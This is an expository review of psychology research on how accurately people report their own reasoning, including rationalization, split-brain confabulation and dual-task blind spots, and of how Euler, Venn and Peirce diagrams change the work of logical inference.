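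Participants then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else. They could change their answer if the argument persuaded them. On the fourth problem, the researchers falsely told people who had answered wrongly that they had given the correct answer, and people who had answered correctly that they had given a common wrong one. The answer and argument attributed to someone else were really the participant's own.

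When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of people said they had noticed it. The researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of those who had not noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for those supporting correct ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed the trick. The rest rejected 58% of their own arguments, with rates of 69% for wrong answers and 43% for correct ones.

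Trouche and colleagues concluded that people judge an argument more critically when they think someone else wrote it. The overall rejection rates are weak evidence for this, because people may have rejected arguments only because they were reluctant to change what they believed was their own answer. The difference in how often they rejected good and bad arguments is stronger evidence, since reluctance alone would have led them to reject both equally often.

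The share of correct answers also rose in the first experiment, from 41% to 62%, but the experiment's design could explain most of the rise. The researchers had attributed the correct answer to everyone who answered wrongly. If everyone had ignored the arguments and kept the answer attributed to them, 59% would have been correct. Some people may also have recognised the correct answer without noticing what was wrong with their old argument.

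The second experiment also tested whether people criticise their arguments as they produce them. Participants first answered each problem quickly and intuitively, then had to write an argument for their answer and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, people changed 13% of their correct answers and 17% of their incorrect ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Having to argue for an answer therefore did little to help people notice that it was wrong.

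This is more direct evidence of rationalization than the card task provides, because people answered before anyone asked them for a reason. But some of them may have had the reason in mind when they gave the quick answer. They were also told to defend that answer, which would have encouraged them to keep it.

Inattention is a more serious problem for the study. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to do well on the logic problems, so the main results may describe people who weren't paying much attention. The detection rates support this concern. In the first experiment, 64% of those who answered the manipulated problem correctly said they noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who answered it wrongly. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%.

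Participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they must have paid some attention when judging them. But they may have been careless when writing their own arguments a few minutes earlier. If so, people who take more care might also criticise their own arguments more. The test had to leave out everyone who noticed the trick, so the results may not apply to better reasoners.

Some people may have claimed to notice the trick only because the question described it to them. Of those who said they had noticed, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could identify the altered problem, when guessing among the five problems would have been right 20% of the time. Others may have noticed but denied it for fear of losing their payment. To test this, the researchers promised half of the participants in the second experiment that they would be paid whatever they said,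 and 48% of this group reported noticing, compared with 44% of the others.

A weak argument can still be useful in a conversation. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a speaker can save effort by starting with a rough argument and improving it when a listener objects. Listeners who judge the argument more critically than she does may find a mistake she missed, even if the argument played no part in how she reached her answer.

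### Strategies that people can describe

Some people can describe how they solve logic problems, at least when the method takes several deliberate steps. Much of the evidence comes from studies of syllogisms, which combine two statements about three categories. For example, if all artists are beekeepers and all beekeepers are chemists, then all artists are chemists.

Marilyn Ford (1995), in *Two modes of mental representation and problem solution in syllogistic reasoning*, studied what 20 people said, wrote and drew as they worked on syllogisms. Some used mainly spatial methods, such as drawing one shape inside another to show that all artists are beekeepers. Others worked verbally, replacing one term with another much as in algebra. For example, they would replace "beekeepers" with "chemists" in "all artists are beekeepers".

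Ford also found that the two groups had trouble with different syllogisms. This is useful evidence because people are unlikely to know which mistakes a method tends to produce. Someone who claimed to picture shapes but had actually substituted words should have made errors like those of the verbal group.

Alison Bacon, Simon Handley and Stephen Newstead (2003), in *Individual differences in strategies for syllogistic reasoning*, confirmed part of this result. From written working and think-aloud reports, they again found that some people reasoned spatially and others verbally. But the two groups differed little in accuracy or in the kinds of conclusions they reached, so the evidence from working notes is firmer than the evidence from errors.

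People can tidy up their method in working notes just as they can in speech, so the notes are not fully independent of what they say. Notes are most convincing when the person needs them to reach the answer. If someone crosses out "beekeepers", writes "chemists" above it and reads off her conclusion, she has made the substitution on the page. Notes she writes only to explain her answer to the experimenter could be justifications like the ones people gave for their card choices.

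Reporting a substitution in the syllogism studies also required less than explaining a card choice would, because people only had to remember a deliberate step. Someone explaining why she chose the 3 may have to know why that card stood out, and she may not know, just as a chess grandmaster may not know why a particular move stood out.

### Sensing that something is wrong

People may also sense that an answer is doubtful without being able to say why. Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 300 people, reported in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011). Participants gave the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

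This feeling of rightness was stronger when the answer came quickly. People can evidently tell how easily an answer came to mind, and they use this to decide whether to keep thinking. But a quick answer can be wrong, so the feeling is an unreliable guide to whether the answer is correct.

To find out whether people sense actual mistakes, researchers often use problems in which logic and belief lead to different answers. In a 1983 study that Evans describes, 71% of people accepted an invalid argument with the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form with the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. When the arguments were valid, 89% accepted the believable conclusions and 56% the unbelievable ones. So both belief and logic influenced people's answers.

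In *Conflict monitoring in dual process theories of thinking*, Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic (2008) looked for a similar conflict in probability problems. A typical problem described a man who sounded like an engineer but had been picked at random from a group of 995 lawyers and five engineers. People thought aloud as they decided whether he was more likely to be a lawyer or an engineer. They hardly ever mentioned how many of each were in the group, and seemed to rely entirely on the description.

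Other measures suggested that the numbers had affected people. When the description and the numbers pointed to different answers, people took longer, looked back at the numbers more often and remembered them better in a surprise test. People evidently looked at the numbers without mentioning them, which is further evidence that think-aloud reports can leave out information that people attend to.

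In 2010, De Neys and colleagues measured how well people's skin conducted electricity while they solved syllogisms. Skin conducts electricity better when a person is aroused. Conductance rose more when logic and belief conflicted, even in people who gave the wrong answer. De Neys interpreted this as a gut feeling that an intuitive answer was not logically justified. But skin conductance doesn't show what someone feels uneasy about, and a person could react to an awkward problem without detecting a mistake.

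*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) lists other evidence that people are intuitively sensitive to logic. For example, they sometimes answer correctly under time pressure, and an argument's validity can affect how much they say they like it. But as the title suggests, they may instead be responding to superficial features that valid arguments often happen to have.

Omid Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic*. Earlier researchers had found that when people judged only whether a conclusion was believable, its validity interfered with their judgments. Ghasemi and colleagues added invalid arguments that varied in how convincing they looked. For example, given that a card with an A always has a 3, and that this card has a 3, neither "it has an A" nor "it does not have an A" follows, but the first seems a better conclusion.

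In three experiments with 113, 137 and 254 people, this superficial plausibility interfered with judgments of believability as much as real validity did. If the same process explains other studies' results, people who sense a conflict may notice that an argument looks wrong without intuitively grasping whether it is valid. Their unease could still prompt them to check an answer, but they would also doubt some correct answers and trust some wrong ones.

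## Why access to one's own reasoning is partial

Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people rely on causal theories explains why shoppers overlooked the effect of the stockings' position. It doesn't easily explain why people choosing homes judged the weight they gave each attribute more accurately than observers did. Other psychologists and philosophers have proposed accounts that could explain both findings. They disagree about whether people ever observe their own reasoning, and whether they could learn to observe more of it.

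### Interpreting one's own mind

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people work out their own beliefs and decisions with the same faculty they use to understand other people. He defends this view against three others that allow people to introspect on their beliefs and decisions. He thinks the faculty receives only sensory information, which includes sights, sounds, mental images, bodily feelings and inner speech, but not the beliefs and decisions behind them.

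Suppose Anna, the recruiter, turns down an applicant. She hears herself think "not this one", feels slightly irritated, and sees that his file is open at a two-year gap. From these clues she concludes that she rejected him because of the gap. A colleague who heard her sigh over the same page might conclude the same thing from fewer clues. Even the words in her head need interpreting, because "not this one" could express a decision or a passing doubt. She interprets them so quickly that she seems to know her own thoughts directly.

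If people work out their reasons by interpreting clues, that would explain why they sound much the same whether they are explaining a real choice or one they never made. A photograph swapped for the one they chose is a misleading clue, and other misleading clues should have similar effects. In a 1980 experiment, Gary Wells and Richard Petty asked students to nod or shake their heads while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test headphones. Those who nodded agreed with the editorial more than those who shook their heads. But nodding may have changed what they thought, in which case they reported their new opinions accurately.

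Hurlburt's participants sometimes reported thoughts without words or images, which are a problem for Carruthers. He can answer that these people were interpreting their situation. For example, someone looking at a price tag could infer that she had been wondering about the price. That answer would be harder to defend if people could accurately report such thoughts when nothing they saw, felt or remembered pointed to them.

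Carruthers accepts that people can introspect on their perceptions and images. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that Carruthers's theory doesn't need this exception, because people could also recognize these states in themselves using the faculty they use to understand others.

### A monitor for one's own beliefs

Rimkevičius (2020) contrasts Carruthers with Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who think that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own mental states. Their book *Mindreading* (2003) describes a very simple mechanism that takes a belief, such as "this applicant is lying", and produces a second belief, "I believe that this applicant is lying". On their view, people don't have to interpret any clues to know what they believe.

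Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting one's own mental state from explaining it. They think people explain their own states with the same general knowledge they use to explain other people's. Someone could therefore know directly that she distrusts an applicant but have to guess why. This fits the older finding that people know the products of their thinking better than the causes. The distinction also makes the theory hard to refute with such findings, since Nichols and Stich can attribute accurate reports to direct detection and errors to bad explanations.

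The theory doesn't obviously explain how people know their attribute weights. If Clara, the house-hunter, decided to put size first, the monitor could detect that intention. But if size swayed her without her forming such an intention, there would be no intention for the monitor to detect.

Brain disorders offer a more direct test of whether people use separate mechanisms to understand themselves and others. If they do, some people should lose one ability and keep the other. If Carruthers is right, anyone who can't interpret other people should have similar trouble with their own beliefs. Nichols and Stich argued that some people with autism struggle to understand others but can describe their own thoughts, while some people with schizophrenia have the opposite problem. Carruthers disputes both claims. Part of the evidence on autism came from three men who wore Hurlburt's beeper. Also, people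 who find it hard to understand others may still understand enough to interpret themselves.

### Explanations after split-brain surgery

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients, known as P.S., two pictures at once. A picture of a chicken's claw went to the left half of his brain, and one of a snowy scene went to the right.

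P.S. then picked related pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", which produces explanations for a person's behaviour whether or not it has information about the cause.

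P.S. gave a false reason and apparently had no sense that anything was missing. But his case can't show how often people with intact brains invent reasons, because he lacked the relevant information only as a result of the operation. Few people have had this surgery, and years of epilepsy may have changed their brains beforehand. The question he was asked also assumed that he had a reason to give.

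The case fits Carruthers's theory, but Nichols and Stich can explain it too. When the monitor they propose has no information, people may guess instead.

### Processes that people overlook

In one experiment, people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. They could see the gorilla easily once they looked for it. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people also miss many of their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

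According to this hypothesis, attention helps determine which information a person can talk about, remember and reason with. A step in someone's thinking may influence her answer without becoming conscious because she is attending to something else. For example, someone estimating how common murder is may recall a few cases and take the ease of recalling them as a sign that murder is common. She may not notice that she is doing this, but Morris thinks she could if she paid attention to it. She probably couldn't notice how her memory found each case, and researchers would have to run experiments to find out which steps people can notice.

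People may also be dimly aware of a step and immediately forget it, much as Ericsson and Simon's model of short-term memory implies. Morris accepts this possibility because paying attention could help in either case.

Noticing one's own thinking is hard because the steps may last a tenth of a second or less, and a person has to watch for them while doing the task itself. People also tend to justify themselves, and they may turn away from unflattering discoveries. These difficulties could explain why simply asking people to introspect often fails, but they also make it hard to refute the hypothesis that training improves introspection. If a training course doesn't work, its supporters can always say that it was too short, so researchers would need to decide in advance how much training should be enough.

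Therapists and meditation teachers often report that their clients learn to notice thoughts they used to miss. Morris doesn't regard these reports as good evidence, since clients may just be learning a new story about themselves. He cites a few experiments that are more informative:

- Adam Hahn and colleagues studied implicit attitudes, the automatic positive or negative reactions that researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. When they directed people's attention to these reactions, people predicted their own test results accurately. They may have detected the attitudes directly, or noticed a feeling and drawn a conclusion from it.
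- Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped photographs of faces, but an interviewer helped some people to describe in detail how they had chosen. These people noticed 80% of the swaps. The interview may have helped them observe their choice, but describing a face at length could also make it easier to remember.
- Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. Their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. They could have improved by learning which outward signs go with mistakes, such as a slow response.

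### When two decisions compete

If introspection requires attention, people should be worse at it when another task is using that attention. Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Limits on Introspection* by asking people after each trial how long they had taken to respond. When people did only one task, their estimates closely followed their true response times.

When two tasks overlapped, however, Corallo and colleagues found that people's estimates of their response times did not include the delay in their second response at all. In such experiments, people might press one button to say whether a tone is high or low and another to identify a plus or minus sign. They respond more slowly to the second signal when it comes soon after the first. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two signals at once but can decide about only one at a time, so the second decision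 has to wait.

In *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010) had people respond to two signals in each trial and then give four time estimates. People estimated their decision time quite well, but were largely unaware that their processing of the second signal had been delayed. When the two signals appeared together, people thought they were about a quarter of a second apart. Marti and colleagues proposed that the first task also occupies introspection, so people don't become aware of the second signal until they have made the first decision.

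Suppose someone takes 100 milliseconds to perceive a signal, 300 to decide how to respond and 100 to press the button. She finishes the first decision 400 milliseconds after the first signal. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, she has perceived it by 150 but can't begin deciding how to respond until 400, so she presses the second button at 800.

| | Second signal after 50 ms | Second signal after 1,250 ms |
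|---|---|---|
| Wait before the second decision | 250 ms | 0 ms |
| True response time | 750 ms | 500 ms |
| Time from becoming aware of the signal to responding | 400 ms | 500 ms |

Both teams found that people's estimates were about the same whether or not the signals were close together. If people were estimating the time in the last row, they should have thought they responded faster when the signals were close together.

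In *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, Bryce and Bratzke (2014) suggested that people judged their speed by how hard the task felt. Having to wait doesn't make the second task harder, so it wouldn't change the estimate. They tested this in two experiments with 16 people each. In one, when the signals were close together, people made more mistakes on the second task, rated it as harder, and thought they had taken longer, as the explanation predicts. The other experiment gave mixed results, and people seemed to use both difficulty and time in their estimates.

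The same experiments offer some evidence that introspection competes with the task for attention. People knew in advance which task they would report on. In one experiment, they did the first task 49 milliseconds more slowly when they were going to report on the second. In the other, they did the second task 86 milliseconds more slowly when they were going to report on the first.

But the competition may not stop people from becoming aware of the second signal. In Bryce and Bratzke (2021), *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, people marked on a timeline when each signal and response had occurred. In all three experiments, they missed the delay when a tone came before a symbol, but noticed at least part of it when the symbol came first. The order shouldn't matter if people can't become aware of one signal while deciding about another.

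Each experiment had only 16 participants, so some of the experiments could have missed a real effect. But an analysis of individual trials also found that people were more accurate when the symbol came first. Bryce and Bratzke think memory explains the difference. When the symbol comes first, the tone and the two button clicks form a rhythm, which people may remember more easily than a mixture of sights and sounds. In their earlier work, people could reproduce the delay on a timeline if they had only watched a replay of someone else's trial, but not if they had done the tasks themselves.

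People retain some information about the delay. *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2022) found that people's estimates of how long the whole trial took reflected the delay. According to *Timing of internal processes*, people's estimates also include the extra time it takes to switch between tasks that don't overlap.

Introspection probably shares some limited resource, such as attention, memory or both, with the thinking it examines. The evidence comes from tasks that last about a second and involve very simple decisions. These tasks show that people can misjudge when they were thinking, which is different from misjudging why they reached a conclusion.

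### Reasons for persuading and learning

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. People who explain a decision may therefore not be trying to describe how they made it, and a false reason can serve both purposes. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be quick to find arguments for their own side and more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

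Mercier worked on the experiment in which people often rejected their own arguments after mistaking them for someone else's. Further support comes from a 1998 study of group discussion, in which David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's four-card task to students working alone and in groups. Only 9% of the students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. This suggests that people can recognise a good argument even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

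If people were just as critical of their own arguments as of other people's, that would be strong evidence against Mercier and Sperber's theory. The theory is less specific about when the reasons people give will be accurate, because the truth is sometimes the most persuasive thing to say. We would at least expect people to give more accurate reasons when listeners can check them.

Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), argues that people also learn from the reasons they invent. Habits, instincts and social norms can lead people to act sensibly without reasoning. A person who works out what belief or desire would have made such an action sensible, and adopts it, can then use it in later decisions. For example, Clara may always turn down ground-floor flats because her parents did. If she says she does so because she worries about burglars, her explanation is false, but it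 might lead her to check the locks when she buys a house.

If Cushman is right, invented reasons should affect what people do next. There is some evidence that mistaken beliefs about past choices do. In 2014, Johansson, Hall and others found that people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to prefer it when they chose again. A person should also learn more about her desires from an action she chose than from one she had to perform, but in the large dissonance replication, reminding people that they could refuse made no detectable difference. This result fits poorly with Cushman's account, which drew on dissonance research, although even people who weren't reminded felt somewhat free to refuse.

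These two theories are compatible with the others because they explain why people give reasons, not what information people have. Anna might know exactly why she rejected an applicant and still give her colleague a better-sounding reason.

### What each account can explain

In the studies of homes and films, some people reported their attribute weights more accurately than others. Differences in how they chose, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most 27% of this variation. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may also have differed in how much they attended to their own thinking. That would fit internal inattentional blindness, but a general test of attention didn't predict accuracy, and nobody measured attention to thoughts in particular. Carruthers would expect people who are good at interpreting others to be good at interpreting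 themselves. The studies couldn't test this, because different people acted as choosers and observers. Nichols and Stich's theory makes no clear prediction about differences in accuracy between people.

Hahn's results suggest that people report some things better when they attend to them, as Morris would predict. Carruthers could reply that attention brings more feelings and inner speech to interpret. Mercier and Sperber could say that the instructions made people try to describe rather than defend themselves. The results on homes and films can't show how much attention helps, because Morris and colleagues told every chooser to pay attention.

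The choosers were more accurate than the observers, which counts against any theory on which people rely only on general beliefs and their visible behaviour. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, so memories of similar choices don't seem to explain the advantage. Direct access would explain it, and so would Carruthers's theory, since the observers couldn't hear the choosers' inner speech or feel their disappointment at a small kitchen. Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't predict the advantage, but this may be a weak test of it, because people filling in an anonymous questionnaire have little reason to persuade anyone.

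### Experiments that could separate them

When Morris reviewed the research in 2025, almost nobody had directly tested whether training people to attend to their thoughts makes them more accurate about how they think. He proposes training people's attention, either by directing it to a particular process or through a general course such as meditation, and then checking whether their reports come closer to independent evidence, such as the attribute weights fitted to their choices. Researchers would also check that people had not just become better at guessing.

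A meditation course is useful for the last step because it teaches nothing about how people choose homes. Researchers could also give observers the same course and show them videos of the choosers making their decisions. If the course helped choosers more than observers, better guesswork probably wouldn't explain the difference.

Morris also suggests testing people on an effect they would be unlikely to guess. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but not when the viewings come one right after another. Someone relying on the theory that familiarity breeds liking would report an influence whether or not the viewings were spread out, while someone who had noticed the influence itself should report it only when they were.

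Even a successful training study might not rule out Carruthers's theory, because people could have learned to notice more of their inner speech, images and feelings. Two other experiments would test the theory more rigorously.

| Experiment | If people interpret themselves | If a monitor detects their intentions | If they overlook their own thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people from using inner speech while they choose | Less accurate reports | No change | Less accurate only if it also takes up attention |
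| Have the same people describe their own choices and other people's | Those who are good at one are good at the other | Little connection | Attention to thoughts predicts accuracy about oneself, but not about others |

Researchers can suppress inner speech by having people repeat a word aloud. They would need a comparison group doing something equally distracting, such as tapping a rhythm, and would have to check that both groups still chose in the same way. If the people repeating a word described the weights behind their choices as accurately as the comparison group did, Carruthers would have to say that they were relying on images and feelings instead of inner speech.

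## How diagrams change the work of logical inference

Someone who solves a problem on paper makes part of her reasoning visible to others. The diagram, formula or text she reads and alters as she thinks is called an external representation, and it can change how much reasoning she has to do. Herbert Simon, who had studied thinking aloud with Ericsson, and the psychologist Jill Larkin tried to explain how a diagram can make a problem easier even when it contains no more information than a written description.

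### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reasoner could infer everything in each one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever she can infer quickly and easily from one, she can infer quickly and easily from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent. But a reader can see a smooth curve or a sudden jump on the graph, and may have to hunt for it in the table. The idea grew out of a debate in the 1970s over whether people have image-like representations in their minds, according to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*

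How much work an inference takes also depends on the reader. Spoken Serbian and Croatian are almost identical, but Larkin and Simon note that people used to one alphabet have great difficulty reading newspapers printed in the other. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may have a similar problem. A diagram is of little use to students who have never learned to make inferences from one.

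Larkin and Simon treat a text as a list of facts and a diagram as a set of facts organised by position. With either one, a reasoner has to search for the facts she needs, recognise that they fit a rule she knows, and infer something new. Diagrams can save work at all three stages, but more at some than at others.

Larkin and Simon measured the saving in search with a problem about two weights that hang from ropes and pulleys. The reader has to work out how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. If the first weighs 1, the tensions in the ropes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The second weight hangs from two ropes, with tensions of 1 and 4, so it weighs 5. Each step is easy, but a reader of the written version has to remember each tension while she looks for the sentence about the next rope.

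Larkin and Simon turned the description into a list of 25 facts and worked out how a simple program would search it. The program checked facts 138 times over the seven steps of the solution. The last step alone took 31 checks, partly because the program had to rule out a third rope holding up the second weight. In the diagram, the next relevant fact is almost always beside the previous one, and the program never has more than two neighbouring places to look.

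The figure of 138 is for a program that reads down a list, and a person who underlined the important ropes would need fewer checks. The comparison also leaves out the work of making the diagram. Still, everyone Larkin and Simon watched try the problem drew a sketch, so people evidently expected it to be worth the effort.

Diagrams can also help with recognition. A geometry problem that mentions two parallel lines and a third line crossing them implies eight angles without mentioning any. A student who draws the three lines can see all eight and pick out the pairs that her theorems apply to. Larkin and Simon thought this advantage was probably more important than the saving in search.

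They expected diagrams to make less difference to inference than to finding and recognising the relevant facts. Once the reasoner has those facts, she applies the same rule in either format. A better rule can save her more work at this stage than a diagram can. If she knows that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a frictionless pulley, she doesn't have to derive it from Newton's laws each time, whether she is reading sentences or looking at a drawing.

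Larkin and Simon also warned that the inferences a diagram makes easy may not be the ones a problem requires. They thought this partly explained why some diagrams don't seem to help.

### One syllogism in sentences and in circles

Suppose that all artists are beekeepers and no chemists are beekeepers. It follows that no chemists are artists, and someone working in sentences could prove it like this:

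1. Suppose that some chemist is an artist.
2. All artists are beekeepers, so she is a beekeeper.
3. No chemists are beekeepers, so she is not a beekeeper.
4. She can't be both, so no chemist is an artist.

Each line is simple, but the reasoner has to think of the first one herself, because neither premise mentions a chemist who is also an artist.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler used circles to teach this kind of logic to a German princess. For the first premise, the reasoner draws the circle of artists inside the circle of beekeepers. For the second, she draws the circle of chemists completely outside the circle of beekeepers. The chemists' circle is then also outside the artists' circle, so the diagram shows that no artists are chemists, even though she drew only the two premises.

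Atsushi Shimojima called this a free ride. Blake, Rodgers and Touloumis explain that a free ride occurs when someone translates information into a new form that makes explicit a fact she would have had to infer from the old one. In this example, it works because circles on paper obey the same rule as classes of people. If A lies inside B and C lies outside B, then C lies outside A. The reasoner doesn't need to know this rule, because she can't draw the circles in a way that breaks it.

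John Venn's nineteenth-century diagrams show the same syllogism differently. The three circles always overlap, and the reasoner shades a region to mark it as empty.

| Region | Shaded because of |
|---|---|
| Artists only | First premise |
| Artists and chemists, not beekeepers | First premise |
| Artists, beekeepers and chemists | Second premise |
| Beekeepers and chemists, not artists | Second premise |
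| Artists and beekeepers, not chemists | Not shaded |
| Beekeepers only | Not shaded |
| Chemists only | Not shaded |

The overlap between artists and chemists has two regions. The first premise shades one and the second shades the other, so nobody can be both an artist and a chemist. This is also a free ride, but the reader has to know what shading means and look at two regions together. In Euler's diagram, she only has to see that two circles are apart.

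### What a drawing has to settle

Suppose that all artists are beekeepers and some beekeepers are chemists. Nothing follows about whether any artists are chemists. But a reasoner who draws the groups as circles has to put the chemists' circle somewhere, and it could miss the artists' circle, cut across it or surround it. If she happens to draw the two apart, she may conclude that no artists are chemists, even though the premises didn't require her to separate them.

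Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander, who studied how people reason with graphics, argued that diagrams are useful because they are specific, which is also why they lead to such mistakes. A simple drawing has to include details that a sentence can leave open. Even a triangle meant to stand for all triangles has three particular angles. But people can see what is true in the one situation a drawing shows, while a set of sentences may fit many situations that they have to consider. On this account, graphics make reasoning easier because they limit what a person can express.

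The disadvantage is greatest when each drawing has to show exactly how two groups are related. If both groups have members, there are five possibilities: the circles coincide, the first is inside the second, the second is inside the first, they partly overlap, or they are apart. "No chemists are beekeepers" fits only the last. "All artists are beekeepers" fits two, because the beekeepers may or may not all be artists, and "some beekeepers are chemists" fits four. A careful reasoner therefore has eight pairs of drawings to consider for the second syllogism, and she can combine some of those pairs in more than one way.

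Logicians can reduce the number of drawings by adopting conventions. *Interpreting logic diagrams* (Sato, Mineshima and Takemura, 2011) describes a version of Euler's system in which partly overlapping circles leave open how the two groups are related, and an x means that at least one person is in a region. But if the artists' circle runs through the overlap between beekeepers and chemists, the reasoner must put the x either inside or outside it, even if the premises don't specify which. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce solved this problem in Venn's diagrams by drawing an x in both places and joining them with a line, which meant that at least one was right. Each convention lets a diagram leave more open, but readers must learn it and can no longer rely simply on what they see.

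Features of a diagram that have no conventional meaning can also mislead people. *Visual bias of diagram in logical reasoning* reports that people sometimes make mistakes because they don't ignore the size and shape of the circles. A person who sees a large circle for chemists and a small one for artists might not consider that all the chemists could be artists, because the large circle won't fit inside the small one.

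In *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams*, people had to decide when no conclusion followed from the premises. Most of those who succeeded worked through the different ways the circles could be arranged. One layout of fixed-size circles made people less accurate and less likely to use this strategy, but the effect was smaller when they could resize the circles. This fits Stenning and Oberlander's account, since people avoided the mistake by not relying on a single drawing.

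### Drawing as proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* traces the history of diagrams for syllogisms from Euler and Venn to Peirce. Peirce went further in the 1890s with existential graphs, a system in which a person proves a conclusion by altering a drawing according to fixed rules.

In the simplest part of the system, writing a letter on the page asserts a statement, and writing two letters side by side asserts both. Drawing a closed curve around something denies it. If A means "she is an artist" and B means "she is a beekeeper", then (A (B)), with brackets in place of curves, denies that she is an artist without being a beekeeper, which means that if she is an artist, she is a beekeeper.

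The reasoner may make only these changes:

- She may erase anything inside an even number of curves, or inside none.
- She may add anything inside an odd number of curves.
- She may copy anything into the same area or an area further in, except into the thing she is copying, and she may erase anything that could have been such a copy.
- She may draw or remove a pair of curves, one inside the other, with nothing between them.

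These rules are enough to prove the first syllogism for any one person, with C for "she is a chemist".

| Drawing | What the reasoner has done |
|---|---|
| (A (B)) and (C B) | Drawn the two premises |
| (A C (B)) | Added C inside one curve |
| (A C (B (C B))) | Copied the second premise next to the inner B |
| (A C (B)) | Erased the copied C and B, which both appear further out |
| (A C (( ))) | Erased the remaining B, which was inside two curves |
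| (A C) | Removed two curves with nothing between them |

The last drawing means that she isn't both an artist and a chemist. Anyone can check each change without knowing what the letters mean. But drawing the premises doesn't produce the conclusion automatically. The reasoner has to make five changes to reach it, choosing each one from those the rules allow. Euler's circles are much easier for this syllogism, but Peirce's graphs can also express combinations of "if", "or" and "not" that a few circles cannot.

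Logicians later proved that Peirce's rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and that they are enough to derive every valid conclusion in this part of logic. In 1994 Sun-Joo Shin proved the same for a system based on Venn diagrams. These proofs answer the old objection that diagrams can illustrate an argument but are too unreliable to serve as one. The proofs rule out false conclusions from true premises only if the reasoner follows the rules, so they can't show whether diagrams make untrained people more accurate.

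### Whether circles help people solve syllogisms

Sato, Mineshima and Takemura (2010), in *The Efficacy of Euler and Venn Diagrams in Deductive Reasoning*, gave syllogisms to students who saw either the premises alone or the premises with a diagram of each. They taught the diagram groups what the diagrams meant but not how to solve problems with them. Later, Sato and Mineshima, in *The Efficacy of Diagrams in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave the same test to another group, using diagrams with lines instead of circles. A short line directly beneath part of a longer one meant that everything in the short line's set was also in the longer line's set.

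Everyone had 20 minutes for 31 syllogisms and chose from five answers, one of which was that none of the others followed.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sentences only | 46.7% |
| Sentences and Venn diagrams | 66.5% |
| Sentences and lines | 80.7% |
| Sentences and Euler diagrams | 85.2% |

The difference between the first and last rows is large, but diagrams may not account for all of it. The diagram groups had received instructions and practice, which could have made them more careful about the sentences. Training can't explain why the Euler group did almost 19 percentage points better than the Venn group, though, because both were trained. Sato and Mineshima also left out seven people in the line group who had failed a test on what the diagrams meant. That could have raised the group's average, but the differences between the groups were similar when those people were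 included.

A diagram might help people understand the premises or combine them. People often take "all beekeepers are artists" to mean also that all artists are beekeepers, and a drawing of one circle inside another corrects this mistake before any reasoning begins. Sato and colleagues argued that Venn diagrams mainly help people understand the premises, while Euler diagrams also spare them some of the work of combining them.

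The argument is less certain because the Venn group in the syllogism test may have done worse partly because their diagrams were harder to read. In a separate experiment from 2011, Sato and colleagues asked people to match sentences to diagrams, without making any inferences. For sentences with "all" or "no", people took 7.3 seconds on average with Euler diagrams and 11.1 seconds with Venn diagrams. For sentences with "some", where the two systems use the same drawings, they took 9.3 and 10.1 seconds. This is weak evidence either way, because the final analysis included only 23 people and the difference between the two kinds of sentence could easily be due to chance.

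The Venn group also had more mental work to do. They saw a two-circle diagram for each premise and had to imagine a third circle in each before they could combine the diagrams. People found the diagrams easier to use when the researchers provided all three circles from the start. The 66.5% therefore reflects the particular drawings people received as well as Venn's system.

The experiment found no significant difference between lines and circles, which suggests that Euler diagrams help people by showing that one thing is within or apart from another, whatever its shape. But with only 21 people in the line group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for circles.

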